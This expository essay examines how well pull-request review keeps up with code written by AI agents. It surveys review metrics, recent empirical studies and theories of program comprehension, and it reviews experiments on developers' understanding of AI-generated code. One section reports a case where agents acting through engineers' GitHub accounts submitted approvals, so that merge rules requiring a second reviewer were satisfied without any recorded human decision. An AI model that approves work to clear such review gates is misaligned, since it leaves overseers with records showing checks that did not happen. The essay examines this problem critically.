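*Time to first approval* runs from when a pull request is opened to its first approving verdict, and reading may take up only a small part of it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) splits the life of a pull request into coding, pickup (from opening to the first human review) and review (from then until merge or closure). It excludes automated reviewers because they comment within seconds, which would cut pickup time to almost nothing and count the wait for a human as review. The review phase still includes nights, meetings and the hours the author spends on corrections. In Manji's team, the time before approval also includes programming, because people and agents opened pull requests before the work was ready for review.

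A long review time is weak evidence of careful review. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,293 security-related pull requests written by agents. These took longer to review and merged less often than agents' other pull requests, which the researchers interpret as closer scrutiny. But a security change may also take longer because it has to wait for the only person on the team who understands the affected code.

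*Changed lines per minute* is the size of a change divided by the time to approval. If a reviewer approves a 400-line change after 20 minutes, the figure is 20 lines per minute. The reviewer can have read for at most those 20 minutes, so the figure is the minimum speed at which they could have read the whole change in that interval. A low figure doesn't show how carefully anyone read the change, but 2,000 lines in two minutes means that nobody read it properly in those two minutes.

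A reviewer who approves a pull request within seconds may have read the code earlier. Over less than three weeks, GitHub cancelled 106 approvals in Manji's repository because the code had changed after the approval. In 29 of those cases, the new commit only brought in the latest version of the shared code. One engineer said that approving again after an update that left the diff unchanged took "close to zero effort". Approving quickly in that case is reasonable, but in the pull request record it can look as if the reviewer approved hundreds of lines in seconds.

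*Comments per thousand changed lines* is 1,000 × comments ÷ changed lines. Agarwal and colleagues adjust for size because a given number of comments means more on a one-line change than on a thousand-line one. The measure misses what reviewers say in chat or in person. It can also include comments from automated reviewers, which wrote about half of the comments in He and colleagues' data. Some human comments don't assess the code either. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found that 26% of human comments on agent-written pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a formatting failure, compared with 2% on human-written pull requests.

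*Approval without comment*, or silent approval, is the simplest sign of a shallow review, but researchers count it differently. He et al. count it as a human review and report it separately. Duma et al. treat a pull request without comments as unreviewed because they can't tell whether anyone looked at it.

*Review rounds* measure how many times a change goes back and forth. Some researchers count a round for each verdict on a new version of the code, and others count one for each exchange within a comment thread. Extra rounds can come from a demanding reviewer or from an agent that misunderstood the first request, while a change that was correct from the start needs only one round.

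*Presence of an independent reviewer* is a yes-or-no measure, and GitHub can answer it only for accounts, not for the people behind them.

### A false alarm and a miss

Suppose agents wrote two pull requests for the online shop. In each case, a colleague of the developer who had prompted the agent approved it.

One pull request adds discount codes in 600 changed lines. Before opening it, the developer spent an hour with a colleague, who read every file and found two mistakes. The developer fixed them and opened the pull request, and the colleague approved it four minutes later without commenting.

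The other is the 400-line cancellation feature, which lets anyone with an order number cancel that order. The colleague didn't look at it until the next morning, then skimmed it and left six comments about variable names and the wording of an error message. The colleague approved the corrected version 24 hours after the developer opened the pull request, and spent ten minutes on it in total.

| Measure | Discount codes | Order cancellation |
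|---|---|---|
| Time to first approval | 4 minutes | 24 hours |
| Changed lines per minute | 150 | 0.3 |
| Comments per thousand changed lines | 0 | 15 |
| Approval without comment | Yes | No |
| Review rounds | 1 | 2 |
| Independent reviewer | Yes | Yes |

The discount code change looks rubber-stamped on five of the six measures, although the colleague had read every line. The cancellation feature looks carefully reviewed on all six, but its measured rate of 0.3 lines per minute is low mostly because it includes the overnight wait. The colleague went through the change at 40 lines per minute.

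Averaging over thousands of pull requests doesn't remove the error caused by unrecorded reading. Averaging helps only when researchers compare two groups in which such reading is equally common. Agent-written and human-written code may well differ here, because the developer who prompted an agent can read the diff in an editor before opening the pull request, and GitHub doesn't record that.

### Why the large studies disagree

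Several studies of public GitHub projects report figures that seem to contradict each other. The study by Duma and colleagues and *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) both use AIDev, a public dataset first published in 2025 that labels pull requests written by agents. Agarwal and colleagues collected the full pull request history of 2,860 repositories up to February 2026. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed comment threads attached to particular lines of code in 300 projects.

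| Study | What it counted | Result for agent-written code |
|---|---|---|
| Duma and colleagues, wide sample | 33,596 pull requests in popular repositories | 61% had no recorded review |
| Duma and colleagues, matched sample | 9,616 pull requests in repositories that also had human-written ones for comparison | 29% had no recorded review; AI tools alone reviewed 41% |
| Chowdhury and colleagues | 3,109 pull requests with at least one comment on a particular line | AI tools alone reviewed 9% |
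| Agarwal and colleagues | Merged pull requests only | Over 50% had no human review in mid-2025, about 14% in early 2026 |
| Zhong and colleagues | 6,519 threads that a person had started on agent-written code | 11.8% more rounds than on human-written code |

The share of agent-written pull requests with a recorded review depends on which repositories are sampled. Duma and colleagues found reviews on 39% in their wide sample and 71% in their matched one. In the matched sample, AI tools were the only reviewers of 58% of the reviewed pull requests, which is the 41% of all pull requests shown in the table. Another 29% had no recorded review, so 70% had no human comment.

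In the same repositories, 69% of human-written pull requests had no human comment, about the same share as for agent-written ones. But people wrote fewer comments on the agents' code, with an average of about 0.43 per agent-written pull request and 0.74 per human-written one, excluding instructions to AI tools and commands to other automated systems. These counts still include remarks such as "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me), and the comparison doesn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes.

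The share of human-written pull requests that appear unreviewed also depends heavily on definitions. Agarwal and colleagues found that about 14% of merged human-written pull requests had no human review, while 69% of those in Duma and colleagues' matched sample had no human comment. Duma and colleagues included abandoned and unfinished pull requests, which people often ignore. They also required a comment, whereas "any human review" in Agarwal and colleagues' data probably includes silent approvals.

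The studies also average differently. Agarwal and colleagues calculate a rate for each repository and then take the mean, so that the largest projects don't dominate. If one repository reviewed 10% of its 900 agent-written pull requests, and nine small repositories each reviewed all ten of theirs, pooling the pull requests would give a review rate of 18%, but the mean across repositories would be 91%.

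The change over time may also explain part of the gap. The share of merged agent-written pull requests without human review fell to the level for human-written ones within about a year, so a 2025 dataset may describe early habits that many projects have since dropped. This drop doesn't mean that independent reviewers took over, since in many cases only the developer who had invoked the agent examined the change. By contrast, a study by Yu and others found that individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time.

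Zhong and colleagues' finding of extra rounds and Agarwal and colleagues' finding of less discussion of agent-written code, both in total and per changed line, can both be true. Zhong and colleagues measured the length of a discussion once someone had started it, so their data leave out pull requests without line comments. For example, if people discussed 40% of human-written pull requests and exchanged three comments each time, the average would be 1.2 comments per pull request. If they discussed only 25% of agent-written ones but exchanged 11.8% more comments each time, the average would be 0.84.

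The same selection probably explains the low 9% in the table. Chowdhury and colleagues included only pull requests with line comments, so an AI reviewer that posts only a general summary would not appear. Their data also left out approvals that had no line comment attached. They classified only 129 of the 3,109 pull requests as approved, but projects merged 1,563 of the 2,456 that had only neutral comments.

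Chowdhury and colleagues also found that projects merged 45% of the pull requests in this neutral group that only AI tools had reviewed, compared with 68% of those that only people had reviewed. They conclude that human involvement is critical. But the causation could run the other way, since maintainers may not bother to comment on a change they don't want.

Labelling code as agent-written or human-written is a problem for all of these studies. Zhong and colleagues count code as agent-written only if an agent's account opened the pull request, so they count agent-written code submitted through a person's account as human-written. Duma and colleagues searched for such cases and removed 1,044 pull requests from their human-written group. In Manji's repository, 428 of the 657 pull requests he links to agents carried no marker of agent authorship. He could check 342 of these and found that agents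 had opened 330. Mislabelling on that scale would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

### Silent approvals as volume grows

He and colleagues avoid some of these problems by following one mid-sized software company over time. They analysed 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with AI. By the end of the study period, the company was labelling about 90% of new pull requests as AI-authored. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level but the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer handled about twice as many on average.

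The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while silent approvals stayed at about 50%. The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, but gave roughly twice as many silent approvals as before. This is what one would expect if reviewers had a fixed amount of attention for detailed feedback.

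Silent approval was thus already common at this company before agents wrote most of its code. Duma and colleagues similarly cite 2013 research by Rigby and Bird as evidence that code review tends to involve few reviewers, brief discussion and quick approval. The change since then is the amount of code reviewed this way.

A short calculation shows what the increase in silent approvals can and can't establish. Let *s* be the share of human reviews that are silent, *u* the share in which the reviewer did not read the change, and *q* the chance that a careful reader writes nothing. If people who skip the reading never comment, then

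s = u + (1 − u) × q, which gives u = (s − q) / (1 − q).

At this company, *s* rose from about 56% to about 69% of human-reviewed pull requests. If half of careful readers write nothing, the unread share rose from 12% to 38%. But if 69% of careful readers now write nothing, the unread share is now zero. Careful readers may well comment less than before, because AI reviewers now comment on most pull requests and probably make many of the remarks that people used to make. The unread share could also be higher than calculated, since a reviewer who hasn't read the change can post comments that an AI wrote. The records don't include *q*, the share of careful readers who write nothing, so they can't show whether the unread share rose.

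People at the company did not treat AI-authored changes more lightly than other changes. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those labelled AI-authored were about as likely to get a human review, drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to be merged or closed after the first human review. The drop in written feedback therefore seems to come from the volume of work and the move to automated review, which affected everyone's code. The company applied the AI label itself, so this comparison is less reliable than the trend over time.

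The same records show that the time pull requests take can mislead a manager about review speed. At the 2025 peak, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took 66 hours or more. That threshold then fell because fewer changes received a written human review. Among changes that did receive one, the threshold was still around 73 hours in 2026, above its earlier level of about 63.

### Approvals that agents submitted

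All of these measures assume that a person did whatever their account did. Manji tested that assumption at his fintech company, where he and two other engineers direct agents that work through the engineers' GitHub accounts. From 3 October 2026, GitHub blocked merges into the main code unless the tests passed and an account other than the author's approved the change. By the end of the study on 16 October, 263 changes had met both conditions, not counting routine updates by a dependency bot.

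For 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came from Manji's own account, and an agent had submitted it. He found these by searching saved transcripts of his agents' sessions for approval commands and matching them to events on GitHub. In 57 of the 71 cases, the change also carried markers of agent authorship, so GitHub recorded one person checking another's work when one agent had written the code and another had submitted the approval.

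Manji does not claim that 71 changes went in without a human decision. Sometimes he made the decision and an agent passed it on, and at other times he left it to an agent he had told to look for faults. He did not record which he had done, and GitHub's records are identical in both cases. Most of the approval commands he found ran a script that approved a change only if all its automated checks had passed. For changes he had not looked at, the approval therefore shows little more than that the checks passed and an AI reviewed the change.

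The other 192 changes relied on approvals from the two other engineers' accounts. Manji had no transcripts from their machines and could not check whether agents had submitted any of those approvals, so 27% is a minimum for this team. On 14 October, one engineer approved eight connected pull requests within ten minutes, each with a written review of 459 to 870 characters. These would count as substantive reviews under any measure based on comments. However, one of the engineers has agents draft reviews, so an agent may have written the text, and there is no way to tell from the records how closely the engineer checked it.

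The study covers one small company, and Manji, its only author, also manages the engineers, so his 27% should not be applied to other teams. But the problem he found would affect any team whose agents act through people's accounts, because a record of an independent reviewer there doesn't establish that a person took part in the review.

### What merge and revert rates can reveal

If approvals are shallow, worse code should get through, and some of the damage should be visible afterwards. He and colleagues looked for that damage in the company's records. Pull requests opened per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Merged pull requests per engineer, the measure the company used for its target, rose to 2.31 times the earlier level. The researchers describe the merge rate as essentially flat, though it fell from 91% to 85%. Reverts,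 which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of the total than before.

The lack of a rise in the revert share is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. If reviewers had approved many changes with little checking and those changes had immediately broken the product, developers would have undone them and the revert share should have risen. The merge rate is less informative, because lenient approval raises it regardless of code quality.

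The flat revert share could hide a good deal of damage, partly because it is measured against all pull requests. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer grew to 1.4 times their earlier level while all pull requests grew to 1.8 times. Reverts therefore became about a fifth less common per pull request, but customers experienced more of them in total.

Small increases in missed flaws would also be hard to detect. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 changes contain a flaw and that reviewers used to catch 50 of them but now catch 25. The number of missed flaws rises by half, from 50 to 75. If developers revert one in ten of those, along with 15 other changes for unrelated reasons, the revert rate rises only from 2.0% to 2.25%, which is easily lost in monthly variation.

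The company's data also record whether a pull request is itself a revert, not whether someone later reverted it. AI-authored pull requests were less likely to be reverts, which shows only that people seldom used the AI label when undoing changes. If a colleague reverted a developer's flawed code, this measure would not count the revert against the developer.

Developers often repair a flawed change instead of undoing it, and bug-fix pull requests per developer grew to 2.6 times their earlier level, compared with 2.1 times for new features. He and colleagues can't tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old defects or with defects in the new AI-written code. To investigate, they checked whether the author of an AI-authored change opened a bug fix in the same repository within seven days. Developers did so 5.3 percentage points more often than after other changes, but they also opened a new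 feature 4.8 points more often, and the difference between the two increases could be due to chance. They appear to have been more active in general, not just in fixing bugs. The check misses fixes by other developers and can't confirm that a fix concerned the same code.

Reverts and quick fixes also depend on someone noticing the problem. The shop's cancellation flaw would lead to neither until a customer complained that a stranger had cancelled their order. A developer would then probably add the missing ownership check in a new pull request, and the records would show a bug fix with no link to the approval that let the flaw in.

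## How programmers come to understand unfamiliar code

Pull request records can't show whether a reviewer understood a change. Researchers studied how people understand other people's code long before AI tools existed, mostly by observing programmers repair or extend an existing program. Their accounts help explain how a reviewer can read every line of a small change and still miss what is wrong with it.

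### Top-down and bottom-up reading

*Program Comprehension During Software Maintenance and Evolution* (von Mayrhauser and Vans, 1995) compares six accounts of how programmers understand code. In all of them, programmers combine what they already know with what they read to build a mental model of the program.

In Ruven Brooks's 1983 account, programmers understand code from the top down. They start with a guess about what the whole program does, then make narrower guesses until one matches particular lines of code. Someone opening the online shop's checkout code might guess that it adds up prices and takes payment, and therefore that it must check somewhere whether the items are in stock. Readers confirm their guesses by spotting recognisable cues that Brooks called beacons, such as a procedure named "Sort" or a statement that swaps two values inside a loop.

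Brooks listed three ways a guess can fail. The reader may not find the code that would confirm it, may find that the same code fits two different guesses, or may find code that they can't explain. In the first case, a reviewer who expects an ownership check in the shop's cancellation feature could notice that it is missing. Top-down reading can therefore reveal missing code, but only if the reader thinks of the rule that the code should enforce.

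Nancy Pennington found in 1987 that programmers work bottom-up when code is completely new to them. They group neighbouring statements into chunks, label each chunk with a word such as "sort", and combine the chunks into larger ones. They first learn the order in which the program does things, then work out what those steps mean in the real world. For example, a line that subtracts "sold" from "pcboards" becomes "reduce the stock of circuit boards by the number sold". Bottom-up readers should be good at catching a plus sign where a minus belongs, because they look at each statement, but they have less reason to think of a statement that is missing.

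Von Mayrhauser and Vans observed programmers switching between these ways of reading as they worked on large programs. A programmer working up from individual statements may recognise a beacon for sorting, guess that the code sorts something, and look for further signs of it. If the search leads to an unfamiliar passage, the programmer goes back to reading statement by statement.

The evidence behind these accounts comes mostly from small programs. Pennington's had 200 lines, and Brooks relied on observing himself. Only one experiment in the survey used a program of more than 40,000 lines, and two used programs of 900 to 40,000 lines. Most of the accounts also assume that the reader wants to understand all the code, but reviewers often don't.

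### Reading systematically or as needed

How much of a program people read before changing it may affect whether the change works. For *Mental models and software maintenance*, Letovsky, Pinto and colleagues (1987) videotaped experienced programmers adding a feature to a personnel database program. Later researchers usually cite the study as Littman and others (1986), after the first author of an earlier version.

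Some of the programmers read systematically, tracing how data moved through the code to learn how the whole program behaved. Others read as needed, looking for where the new feature could go and studying the code around it. Only the systematic readers modified the program successfully, because they had learned how its parts affected one another. Without that knowledge, the others missed interactions between their change and the rest of the program.

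The programmers chose their own strategies, so the systematic readers may have been better programmers to begin with. The program was also small enough to read in full, which few commercial systems are. A reviewer at a large company can't trace all the data in a system before approving a change, but can trace the data the change affects.

### Naur's theory of a program

The computer scientist Peter Naur doubted that reading alone could give programmers the understanding they need. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argued that the main product of programming is the knowledge programmers build up, and that the code and documentation are secondary. He called this knowledge a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. Someone who has a theory of an activity can do it and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program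 can tell which part of the real world each piece of code deals with, why the piece is the way it is, and how best to change the program to meet a new demand.

Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. One group had written a compiler that worked well, and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. The first group gave the second group the annotated code, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice. In several major cases, the second group proposed patches to do things the compiler's structure could already handle, although the documentation discussed that structure at length. The first group spotted these cases immediately and suggested simple solutions that used the structure.

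The first group was in effect reviewing the second group's proposals. Naur points out that programmers can usually make a change correctly in many ways, and that only someone with the theory can tell which ones fit the program and which erode it. A reviewer without the theory could therefore confirm that a patch works and approve it without noticing that it makes the next change harder. The second group got the compiler it wanted, but other programmers later took it over without the first group's guidance, and about ten years on, their additions had made the original structure ineffective.

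Naur concluded that people can't put a program's theory into writing at all, and that nobody can rebuild it from documentation alone. His evidence doesn't support a claim that strong, because he relied on his own experience and what people involved had told him, without measurements or a comparison group. In the compiler case, one motivated team didn't learn enough from one set of documents, but they might have learned more from better ones.

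### What a diff leaves out

Understanding is also the main difficulty in code review. Bird and Bacchelli, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (2013), observed and interviewed developers at Microsoft, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and classified hundreds of review comments. Finding defects was the main reason people gave for reviewing code, but only a small proportion of the comments concerned defects, and most of those were about minor logical errors. Many interviewees said their main challenge was understanding the change. Their review tools did not meet most of their needs for understanding.

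The theories help explain why a diff is hard to understand. A bottom-up reader gets fragments of several files and has to guess how they connect. A top-down reader needs to know what the change is for, and the diff may not include the reason. It also leaves out the solutions the author rejected and the author's knowledge of the rest of the program. The reviewer has to work out the intent from other sources.

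In *Code Review Comprehension*, Wurzel Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues (2025) watched ten reviewers, most of them with long experience, think aloud while working through 25 real changes from their own queues. The researchers interpreted the sessions using a model by Stanley Letovsky, in which a reader needs to know a program's goals, what its code does, and which code serves which goal.

Reviewers gathered context before inspecting the code in 23 of the 25 reviews, and already knew enough to skip this step in the other two. They used the pull request's title and description in 21 reviews and the team's issue tracker in 11, and had to consult other pull requests in a fifth of the sessions. Five of the ten reviewers stressed the value of agreeing on a solution with the code's author beforehand.

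Reviewers used this context to form an expectation of how the author would solve the problem, and some also imagined an ideal solution. They then compared the actual code with both. One said, "This is pretty much what I expected to see. So I'll just approve it." The comparison is quick and shows where the author did something surprising, but it can't reveal a mistake that is also in the reviewer's expectation.

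Reviewers did not always aim for full understanding. Some concentrated on one aspect of the change or read only part of it. In shallow reviews, they relied on signs such as passing tests or another reviewer's expertise. Ordinary reviews may well be shallower than those in the study, because the participants had been recommended as great reviewers or had long experience, and one thought that being watched had probably made him more thorough. The study did not score the reviews, so it can't show which way of reading finds the most defects.

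### A ten-line change that breaks another file

An invented change to the online shop shows how the way a reviewer reads can decide whether they find a fault. A developer asks an agent to show customers their order history with the newest order first. The agent edits the function that fetches a customer's orders and adds a test, changing ten lines in all:

```
 def orders_for(customer):
-    """All orders the customer has placed."""
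+    """All orders the customer has placed, newest first."""
     orders = db.find_orders(customer.id)
-    orders.sort(key=lambda o: o.placed_at)
+    orders.sort(key=lambda o: o.placed_at, reverse=True)
     return orders

+def test_newest_order_comes_first():
+    customer = make_customer()
+    old = place_order(customer, date(2025, 3, 1))
+    new = place_order(customer, date(2026, 3, 1))
+    result = orders_for(customer)
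+    assert result == [new, old]
```

The change does what the developer asked, and the test passes. But the shop also gives a discount to customers whose first order was at least a year ago, and the code for that is in another file, which the agent did not touch:

```
def is_loyal(customer):
    first_order = orders_for(customer)[0]
    return years_since(first_order.placed_at) >= 1
```

The "[0]" takes the first item in the list, which used to be the oldest order and is now the newest. If the customer in the test returns to the shop on 1 October 2026, the old code would find an order from 19 months earlier and give the discount, while the new code would find one from seven months earlier and refuse the discount. Only customers who haven't ordered for over a year now qualify. The existing test for the discount still passes because it uses a customer with a single order.

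A reviewer who reads the diff bottom-up will correctly conclude that the function sorts orders by date in descending order. A top-down reviewer will guess that the change puts the newest order first and find the evidence in "reverse=True", the description and the test name. Both can understand all ten lines and approve the change. They fail at the first step of the chain from reading to acting, because the line that now gives the wrong answer is not in the diff.

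A systematic reader finds the fault by following the list of orders out of the function and into each piece of code that uses it. This reader will reach the discount, where the name "first_order" shows what its developer had assumed. An as-needed reader is likely to stop at the order history page, because the request was about that page. A top-down reader could also find the fault by asking which code depends on the old order of the list.

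The reviewer doesn't need to read the whole program here, because searching for the function's name will list every place that calls it by that name. But the search would miss, for example, a weekly report that reads the same list from a saved file. A colleague who had built the discount might remember the connection without searching. Like the first group in Naur's compiler story, this colleague would probably also suggest a simpler solution, leaving the shared function alone and reversing the list on the history page.

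The example shows that tracing can find a fault that close reading of the diff misses, but not how often such faults occur or how often reviewers trace far enough to find them.

### When the author is an agent

If a colleague had written the ten lines, the reviewer could ask why they changed the shared function instead of the history page. The colleague might remember weighing the two, or admit to not having thought about it. If an agent wrote them, the developer who prompted it can explain the request but may never have considered where to put the change, in which case no person had a reason for putting it there.

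Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, write that people who wrote a piece of code can check it against their memory of what they wrote and why, while people who have never seen it must trace what it does and judge that against a description of the task. The researchers expect developers who generated the code by prompting to fall somewhere in between. An independent reviewer of an agent's change is in the position of someone who has never seen the code.

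Agents can, however, leave records that human authors seldom do. A team can keep the prompt, which gives the goal, and the session log, which lists the files the agent opened and the searches it ran. In the shop example, the log could show whether the agent looked for other code that used the list of orders. If it hadn't, the reviewer would know to look. Reviewers can also ask the agent which files call the function and check the answer with a search. Asking why it chose this design is less useful, because it may give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with how it produced the code, and the reviewer has little to check that reason against.

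In *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants*, Qiao, Shihab and Hundhausen (2025) reviewed 31 studies of AI tools that help people understand code and found that the tools' explanations were often inaccurate or unclear. The studies date from 2022 to 2024, so the tools were older than today's coding agents, which may explain code better.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether prompts, logs and an agent's answers can make up for the missing author in code review. Naur's compiler story gives some reason for doubt, because the second group had extensive documents and still misjudged the design. But those programmers had no agent to answer their questions or list every use of a function within seconds.

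Naur's theory also suggests a longer-term risk. He wrote that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if the program keeps running. He added that the death becomes apparent when nobody can respond intelligently to a request for a change. If developers keep merging changes that nobody understands, a program could reach that state while the whole team is still employed. Some researchers call this growing gap in understanding cognitive debt.

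Naur assumed that only people who know the real-world activity behind a program can change it well. Agents can now modify programs whose theory nobody holds, so these programs, which he called dead, may remain changeable for much longer than he expected. The structure of the compiler in his example took about ten years to lose its usefulness, and coding agents have not been widely used for long enough to show whether the programs they maintain will deteriorate in the same way.

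## How well developers understand code that AI wrote for them

In the most direct experiment so far, Oertel and colleagues found that developers tend to understand code they had an AI write less well than code they wrote themselves, but better than code they have never seen. Results from other experiments range from a large loss of understanding to no detectable loss. They differ partly because the experiments tested understanding of different things, and partly because participants used the AI in different ways.

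### Searching one's own code for planted faults

Oertel and colleagues gave 35 students, university staff and professional developers three small Java problems: removing the final line break from a piece of text, turning a percentage into a grade, and calculating an invoice. Each participant solved one problem without AI and another with an AI chat tool, and only read the description of the third. The researchers varied which problem went with which condition.

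The researchers told participants that the study was about code quality and efficiency, because participants who expected a test of understanding might have studied the code unusually hard. For the same reason, participants read each problem description before learning whether they would write the solution, use the AI or skip the problem. Each solution had to pass a set of tests before the participant could move on.

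The experimenter then put mutations, small deliberate faults, into the working code. A plus sign might become a minus, or a condition might be reversed. Participants searched for four mutations in each of the two programs they had produced, and for five in a ready-made solution to the third problem. They could use only the problem description and an example of the code in use.

| Measure | Self-written | Written with AI | Unseen |
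|---|---|---|---|
| Mutations found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average search time | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Share of marked lines that were not mutations | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |
| Modelled time per mutation found | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |

The modelled times adjust for the problem, task order, and the participant's experience and skill. They were 2.7 times as long for unseen code as for self-written code, or 168% longer. The paper mistakenly states in one sentence that participants took 268% longer on self-written code than on unseen code.

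The difference between AI-written and unseen code is large and very unlikely to be due to chance. The difference between AI-written and self-written code is less certain, since its p-value of 0.043 is only just below the usual 0.05 threshold. If it is real, it amounts to about one more missed fault for every twelve planted. Participants finished programming about ten minutes sooner with the AI (14 min 31 s against 24 min 41 s) and spent only half a minute longer searching for faults, so on problems this small the extra search time was a fraction of the time saved. That comparison leaves out the consequences of the faults they missed.

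The search was partly a test of memory. Participants said they remembered the original code for 59.3% of the mutations they found in self-written code and 34.3% of those they found in AI-written code. Memory helped because each program was correct until the experimenter altered it. When an agent introduces a flaw, it is there from the start, so the developer has no correct version to remember. The mutations also changed existing code, so the experiment has little bearing on omissions such as the online shop's missing ownership check.

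Before the search, 33 participants rated their understanding of both solutions from 1 to 5. Eighteen gave the two the same rating, 12 rated the self-written code higher and 3 rated the AI-written code higher. The ratings were somewhat informative, since each extra point was associated with about 20% less time per mutation. After the researchers revealed what the study was about, every participant agreed that they generally understand generated code less well than their own, but by then they knew which answer the researchers might expect.

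Each solution was a single method, a named block of code that does one job. The AI was Qwen3-32B, a fairly small model that the researchers ran themselves with step-by-step reasoning turned off. In trial runs, it failed the grade problem all ten times when given only the description, so participants who drew that problem probably had to work out what was wrong. A stronger model would remove that reason to read the code. Chat users also have to copy the code over and fit it in, which a coding agent does itself. People who use agents may therefore be closer to the unseen condition, although this experiment can't show it.

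### Five other experiments

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) asked students about websites they had just built with an agent. *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025) asked participants about an existing program they had just extended with Copilot. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested what developers had learned about an unfamiliar library, which is ready-made code for other programs to use. *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding* (Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people could explain their work and apply it to new tasks. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026) used AI only to help people read short pieces of code that the researchers had prepared.

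| Study | Participants | Conditions compared | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balepur and colleagues | 54 computer science students | Coding agent or limited chatbot | Agent users more than 0.8 standard deviations lower |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 mostly junior developers | AI assistant or none | 50% or 67% on a quiz |
| Qiao and colleagues | 15 graduate students | Copilot or none | 7.27 or 7.86 out of 15; difference within chance |
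| Alakmeh and colleagues | 21 people | AI or none | No major difference |
| White and colleagues | 20 computer science students | Chatbot for explanations or none | 3.22 or 3.23 out of 4; difference within chance |

The students in the agent experiment built a variant of tic-tac-toe, not knowing they would be questioned afterward. The agent edited their files directly, and they could accept or reject its changes. The chatbot couldn't see their code and gave at most five lines of generic code at a time, so its users had to write or adapt most of the program themselves. Balepur and colleagues therefore compared two kinds of AI help, and the agent's disadvantage might be larger or smaller in a comparison with people working without AI.

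Each student then answered 12 questions about their own code. Half asked which elements or functions it contained. The others showed a snippet and asked what it was for, or how the website would behave if the snippet changed. Agent users did worse on every type of question except the one about changing the snippet. That exception matters for review, because a reviewer needs to predict behaviour more than to remember function names. But each student answered at most three questions of that type, so the experiment could easily have missed a real gap.

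Shen and Tamkin instead measured whether people learn a tool while an AI helps them use it. According to InfoQ (2026), a technology news site, their participants had used Python at least weekly for a year or more but did not know Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. They completed two tasks and then took a quiz on debugging, reading code and concepts. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance, but scored 17 percentage points lower on the quiz, or a quarter fewer correct answers. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) incorrectly describes this gap as a 17% reduction. Anthropic, whose researchers ran the experiment, reports that the gap was widest on debugging questions.

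A reviewer who hasn't learned a library will have trouble with every later change that uses it, so the result is relevant to checking an agent's work. But it doesn't show how well the participants understood the programs they had just submitted.

Qiao and colleagues tested a task closer to ordinary maintenance work. Their participants added features to a 3,818-line sports web application, first without Copilot and then with it, for up to 30 minutes each. With Copilot, they completed the first part of a feature in half the time and passed an average of 7.2 of the 13 tests, compared with 4.2 without it. Their comprehension scores did not rise along with these results. One participant who passed nine tests scored zero out of four on predicting what would happen if a piece of the code were missing.

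All 15 participants worked without Copilot first. They knew the application better when they switched to Copilot, which should have raised their second score, but they may also have been tired. A study this small could have missed a moderate effect in either direction, so it supports the claim that working code doesn't prove understanding more strongly than the claim that Copilot leaves understanding unchanged.

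The result from White and colleagues is even weaker evidence of no effect, because their questions were too easy. Participants got full marks on about half the tasks, with or without the chatbot, leaving little room for AI to help. The code was 30 to 70 lines long and stayed on screen during the quiz.

The same experiment does suggest that reading code with AI takes more effort than people notice. A small motor on the participant's shoulder or arm vibrated every few seconds, and the participant pressed a button in response. Slower responses indicate that the main task is taking more attention. Responses were 11.2% slower with the chatbot, yet participants rated the work as no more demanding. About a quarter said they had relied on its explanations instead of reading the code.

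In the remaining study, as summarized by Oertel and colleagues, Alakmeh and colleagues found little difference between the conditions overall. But when participants were divided by how they worked, a group they call AI-steered did well only while they had the AI, and struggled to explain the code or transfer what they had done. An average can hide such a group if other participants use the AI without losing understanding. The study had only 21 participants, though, so each group must have been small.

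### What people who kept their understanding did

The evidence is strongest for writing some of the code oneself, because researchers randomly assigned people to write more or less of it. Writing a line means deciding what it should do and how it fits with the rest of the code. Five participants in the mutation experiment also said that mistakes they made while programming showed them where to look for faults.

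Even among participants who used AI, those who left more of the work to it did worse. Oertel and colleagues found that participants were slower to find mutations when more of their final code came from the model, and when they had pasted more of the problem description into their prompts. Among students using Balepur and colleagues' agent, some did part of the design themselves by turning requirements into code terms, for instance by naming the variable to display and the page element to put it in. They answered 74% of the comprehension questions correctly on average, compared with 65% for those who copied the requirements.

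Changing the agent's code afterwards may not have the same effect. The 15 students who edited or rejected some of the agent's changes averaged 66%, the same as the 20 who accepted a whole set of changes with one click. Some students appear in both groups, which makes the two habits harder to compare.

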